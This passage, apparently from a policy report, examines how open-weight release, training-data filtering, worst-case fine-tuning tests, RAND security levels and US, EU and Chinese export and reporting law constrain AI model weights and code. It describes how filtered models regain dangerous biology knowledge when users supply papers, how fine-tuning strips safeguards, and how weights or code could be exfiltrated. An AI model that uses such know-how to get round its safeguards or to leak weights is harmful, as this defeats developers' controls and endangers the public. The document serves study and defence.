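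Filtering works less well if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped, but no combination of safeguards in the study withstood every attack. The researchers reply that someone who can search for a paper could also read it, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a beginner who needs the paper explained and connected with others.

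The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, expecting this to make the truth harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A company can leave specialised virology out of a general chatbot without most customers noticing, though the chatbot would be less useful to vaccine researchers. Finding flaws in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing one well, so filtering out hacking knowledge would probably make a model worse at programming, which customers pay for. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the maker of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate library of the missing material, which would combine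 filtering with vetted access. They published their own models, so other researchers can look for weaknesses they missed.

### Testing a model at its worst

Before publishing weights, a developer can also try to find out how dangerous other people could make them. Earlier tests of open-weight models mostly measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, which gives little indication of what somebody could do with an altered version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made private versions of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

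One standard for judging the altered gpt-oss was OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving beginners real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3, a hosted model, to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. It did worse than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or hacking.

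The second standard was marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the altered version scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues had not tried to make the rival models more dangerous, so this comparison probably exaggerates the risk gpt-oss added. Like other estimates of marginal risk, it also leaves out the combined effect of many releases.

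Wallace and colleagues also found little benefit from OpenAI's decision to cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. The two treatments were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Half as many biology texts may still contain every important fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely. Their models were also much smaller than a commercial system and were trained on much less carefully prepared text, so their result may not carry over to the largest models.

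OpenAI's test is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, and any developer with enough money could copy it. But its result applies only to the methods of August 2025. Somebody may later connect the same weights to a better harness or find a better way to train them, and OpenAI can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The company also set the risk level, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own model had passed. Open weights at least let a well-funded outsider repeat the tests, which nobody outside Anthropic could do with Mythos.

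Researchers had not solved these problems a year later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of how fine-tuning weakens safeguards, including some in which the user meant no harm.

### Where each restriction acts

The restrictions affect different steps between the laboratory and the eventual use.

| Restriction | Leaving | Circulating | Being adapted | Being used |
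|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | No effect | Supports requests to remove public copies | Binds people who choose to comply | Binds people who choose to comply |
| Staged release | Delays it | No effect after release | Delays it | Delays it |
| Application-only download | Limits the first recipients | No effect after a leak | Only through the licence | Only through the licence |
| Vetted access | Keeps the weights in, but lets answers out | Leaves only answers and credentials to trade | Prevents changes to the weights, but not new harnesses or distillation | Lets the company monitor customers and close accounts |
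| Filtering of training data | No effect | No effect | Makes missing knowledge harder to restore | Limits what the model knows, but not what users give it |
| Worst-case testing | Can stop or delay a release | No effect | Estimates what others could achieve | Estimates the danger, but prevents nothing after release |

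## Security duties and export law

These restrictions depend on a laboratory being able to keep its files private. Companies mostly decide for themselves how well to guard them, although the European Union and two American states have begun to impose security duties. Export law is older and much broader, but it hardly regulates published code.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists for its 2024 study of how to protect AI model weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by the skill, money and time behind an operation. The classes range from a single person with a few days and up to $1,000 to about a thousand experts with years and up to $1 billion. Each class has a matching security level, which a laboratory reaches if its defences would probably stop that class of attacker.

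| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Updates software, limits access, requires a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Keeps weights only on servers, tracks every copy, hires outside reviewers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Lets few people near the weights, sets up two independent layers of defence |
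| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolates the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolates the weights almost completely, probably with government help |

To build the levels, RAND asked specialists to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 ways of reaching weights would be for each class of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest level for whose attackers the method scored above 1. Eight methods are probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states.

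The specialists agreed much more about criminals than about states. Many who worked in national security told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore less certain than the others, and may be too low.

RAND considers dishonest employees one of the biggest risks to a laboratory at SL2, which has no defences designed to stop them. Linwei Ding, for example, copied Google's files as an authorised user. A laboratory at SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions.

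The limit on outgoing data at SL4 takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose a laboratory stores a model as large as Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes, on machines whose only outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second. Copying the model would take

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 1.56 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 18 \text{ days},$$

so the security team has more than two weeks to notice. Customers' answers can still get through, because text takes up very little space.

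### What companies claim

The leading laboratories do not appear to publish their own RAND levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher says the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and gives a personal estimate instead.

Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it began applying the third level, ASL-3, which it designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most employees from stealing model weights, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. ASL-3 is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3 without the hardest cases SL3 covers. One of Anthropic's measures limits traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights.

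Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework does refer to RAND's levels, but only as recommendations. It recommends about SL2 for a model that could help someone make biological weapons, and higher levels for a model that could speed up or automate AI research. Neither company's document is an independent finding that the company's servers meet the standard. SL5 is even further from being met. A first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for AI data centres, appeared only in May 2026.

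### OpenAI's shared repository

Insiders sometimes describe security differently from company documents. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anybody with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some staff had warned management and the board before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Three of the five people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the closed environments where researchers test new models.

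OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the people said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

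The two accounts are largely compatible, since a company can restrict access to its weights and still let hundreds of engineers read its training code. Anonymous former colleagues may exaggerate, but Hacktron's researchers gave their claims some independent support by reaching the shared repository through an employee's account. The two sides mainly disagree about how valuable the repository's contents are. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources called them "algorithmic secrets", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description unless the two sides disagree about which details are critical.

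The report followed the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Prosecutors charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, and they say he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Access controls on model weights would not have prevented either act.

### Weights and code need different protection

RAND's 2024 study explicitly excludes the protection of source code. Some of the measures at each level, such as stronger logins and checks on suppliers, also protect code, but those that rely on the size of the weights do not. Claude Code's 512,000 lines would come to about 20 megabytes at 40 characters a line. A thief could copy them in 20 seconds over a connection that would take 18 days to copy Kimi K3's weights.

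Engineers also need to read and change training code every day, whereas most people who use weights only need the model's answers. A harness that runs on customers' computers is even harder to protect, because the company has to send them the code. The company can make that code hard to read, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, or keep the most valuable parts on its own servers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a second set of five levels for the methods and know-how behind a model. They found 44 ways to obtain this knowledge, and the specialists they consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit people, for example through casual conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the part that the work requires, rather than, for example, keeping everything in a single repository that every programmer can read.

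Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and level 3 adds formal classification of data and a programme to detect dishonest insiders. At levels 4 and 5, a laboratory might need shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on its researchers' travel. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights.

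They may be wrong to be. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years of such improvements would reduce the computing power needed to an eighth:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24/8} = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

Many of those improvements were published, so a thief would gain less than this from any one laboratory. Strict secrecy would also slow the laboratory's own research, because people who can't discuss their work make fewer discoveries. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

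### Why published code is outside American export rules

The Export Administration Regulations cover most goods, software and technology that leave the United States, except weapons and a few other categories that other agencies control. Not every covered item needs a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The requirement depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Covered items that are not on the control list are labelled EAR99, and exporters can send them to most customers abroad without a licence. Ordinary AI code usually falls into this group.

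Published software is not covered, except for some encryption software and computer files that are ready to use for making a gun. The official online text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, counts software or technology as published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Separate exclusions apply to the results of fundamental research and the contents of published patents.

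Exempting published code from export licensing has a practical justification, since a licence requirement can't keep a foreign army from getting code it can download. The exemption also has a constitutional justification. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. No court appears to have decided whether it also protects model weights, which hardly anybody can read.

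When a laboratory attaches conditions to a release, it can be unclear whether the model counts as "published" and is therefore outside the export rules. The definition mentions restrictions on dissemination but not on use. LLaMA's original licence forbade recipients to pass the weights on, so they were probably not "published" when Meta sent them to researchers. Llama 2's terms forbid using the model for war but let people redistribute it, which suggests that it is outside the export rules, although a lawyer could argue the other way.

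### The control on closed weights

The only American export control aimed specifically at model weights existed for 22 months, and the government never enforced it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created the control-list entry, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. The entry covered the weights of certain closed models that had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, collects estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took five times that many calculations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about a seventh as many.

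Open-weight models were exempt because their weights were already public and so outside the regulations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. Officials also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. The same rule exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, because people could already get the same capabilities elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so most closed models would have become exempt within a year of release.

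The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also applied to more than exports of files. In it, the bureau told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model that 4E091 would cover.

Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the announcement did not specifically mention model weights. An announcement can't repeal a regulation, and the rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters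 to keep checking their transactions against the rule because the government has five years to pursue a violation.

The department formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The replacement concerns chips and the computing power they provide. It aims to stop restricted customers from using American chips through data centres in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

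According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. That is enough to run almost any model and to fine-tune many, but far too little to train a leading one quickly.

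The new rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to tell companies that renting out computing power was a service, not an export, and that it had asked Congress for more authority. The older guidance also suggests that a company does not export a model by using it to answer questions from abroad, though this does not appear to have been tested in court either.

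### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation excludes software "in the public domain" from its control list. Its definition resembles the American one but adds that copyright alone does not take software out of the public domain, which clarifies the position of open-source code. The list has no entry for ordinary language models but, like the American list, includes some software designed to control programs that break into computers. An unpublished hacking agent could therefore need a licence when a chatbot would not.

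Unlisted software can also need a licence if it is for military use in a country under an arms embargo and the exporter knows this or the authorities have told them. The definition of military use is narrow and mainly covers parts for weapons and equipment for making or testing them, so a chatbot like ChatBIT, which summarises foreign news for officers, might not qualify. It is also unclear whether China counts as embargoed, because the EU's embargo rests on a 1989 political declaration that member states interpret differently.

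Another provision covers software specially designed for covert surveillance. An exporter who learns that a customer intends to use such software for repression must notify the authorities, who decide whether a licence is needed. General image-recognition code would probably fall outside that definition, even if a police force later built it into a camera system.

### Duties to protect weights and report their theft

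Export rules apply to the sender, but they don't require a laboratory to guard against theft. Europe, California and New York have started to address this for the largest models.

| Law | Protection of weights | Reportable theft | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | "Adequate" security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days under the code |
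| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Largely follows California's after amendment | 72 hours |

The AI Act's security duty binds makers of the most powerful general models, normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Following the voluntary code is one way to comply. Signatories have to name the attackers they defend against, including insiders and non-state groups. They do not have to protect a model weaker than one anybody can download, an exemption like the one in the abandoned American rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed, while Meta refused.

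California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Training LLaMA took roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the law would not have applied to its leak. Even a company above the threshold would not have to report to the state under this provision if a foreign intelligence service stole its best model and nobody was hurt. The public might therefore learn of the theft only if the thief disclosed it. If someone was hurt, the company might be unable to tell whether the injury resulted from the theft.

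None of the three laws focuses on source code. The AI Act's requirement of "adequate" protection might oblige a company to guard code that gives access to the weights, but the detailed measures in the code of practice mostly cover the weights. Other laws cover part of the gap. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, American securities rules will require them to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

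### China

China's government encourages companies to publish their models. Luong describes cheap electricity for data centres and subsidies for users as part of a policy to spread AI through the economy. Most Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, and no published Chinese rule appears to forbid this in general.

China's government can restrict the export of AI technology. Since 2020, its list of technologies that need an export licence has included systems for recommending content and some interactive AI technology. Its export-control law also covers dual-use technology and related data. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, a company founded by Chinese engineers, under the export rules. Manus is known for an agent that runs on other companies' models, so the review suggests that Chinese officials may regard a harness,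 the software built around a model, as technology worth controlling. It is unsettled how they would treat someone who posted the same code online.

### One program, four ways out

Suppose Alder, the imaginary laboratory, is in California and has written code for training language models. The code is not designed for weapons or hacking and contains no unusual encryption.

If Alder publishes the code on GitHub under an open licence, the export rules no longer apply to it, and a Chinese military institute may download it like anyone else. But American rules also restrict what citizens and companies may do for foreign military intelligence services, so an Alder engineer who flew out to install the program for one could still need a licence.

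If Alder accidentally leaves the code in a public software package, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, its status is harder to classify. The American definition does not specify who must release the software or whether the release must be deliberate. Alder's copyright notice forbids copying, which might count as a restriction on dissemination. The nearest official guidance is an old example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), about a researcher who publishes without the clearance that a government grant requires. The export rules did not apply to that publication, although the researcher could face penalties under other laws. By analogy, the rules probably do not apply to Alder's exposed code either, but the researcher, unlike Alder, meant to publish.

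Alder keeps its copyright and can send takedown notices. It may also have a trade-secret claim against a competitor who knew the exposure was a mistake, although that claim weakens as the code spreads. Alder does not have to report the exposure to California, because no weights were leaked.

A thief who copies the code from Alder's servers commits several crimes, regardless of the export rules. Taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is economic espionage, the offence of which a jury convicted Ding. Sending the code abroad may also violate export rules if the destination or recipient requires a licence, and anyone who knowingly buys the code afterwards can be liable too. The law is least clear if the thief then posts everything on a public forum. The definition of "published", read literally, might cover the stolen code from that moment, in which case the export rules would no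 longer apply to people who download it. The thief would still be guilty, and Alder could still bring claims against the downloaders.

In the last case, an Alder researcher emails unpublished code privately to a foreign military institute, which counts as an export. The code is probably EAR99, so whether Alder needs a licence depends largely on the recipient. China's National University of Defense Technology, for example, is on the American Entity List, and Alder would need a licence to send it any item covered by the regulations. The same applies to military intelligence organisations in China and several other countries. If a Chinese military institute is neither on the Entity List nor a military intelligence organisation, the military-use rule covers only certain listed items, and Alder might not need a licence.

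The researcher might say that the email was part of a joint paper. The regulations treat a manuscript or algorithm as published if its author sends it to co-authors or to people doing fundamental research, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. It is unsettled whether a whole training program qualifies and how firm the intention must be. If Alder published the code first, the institute could download it without anyone needing a licence.
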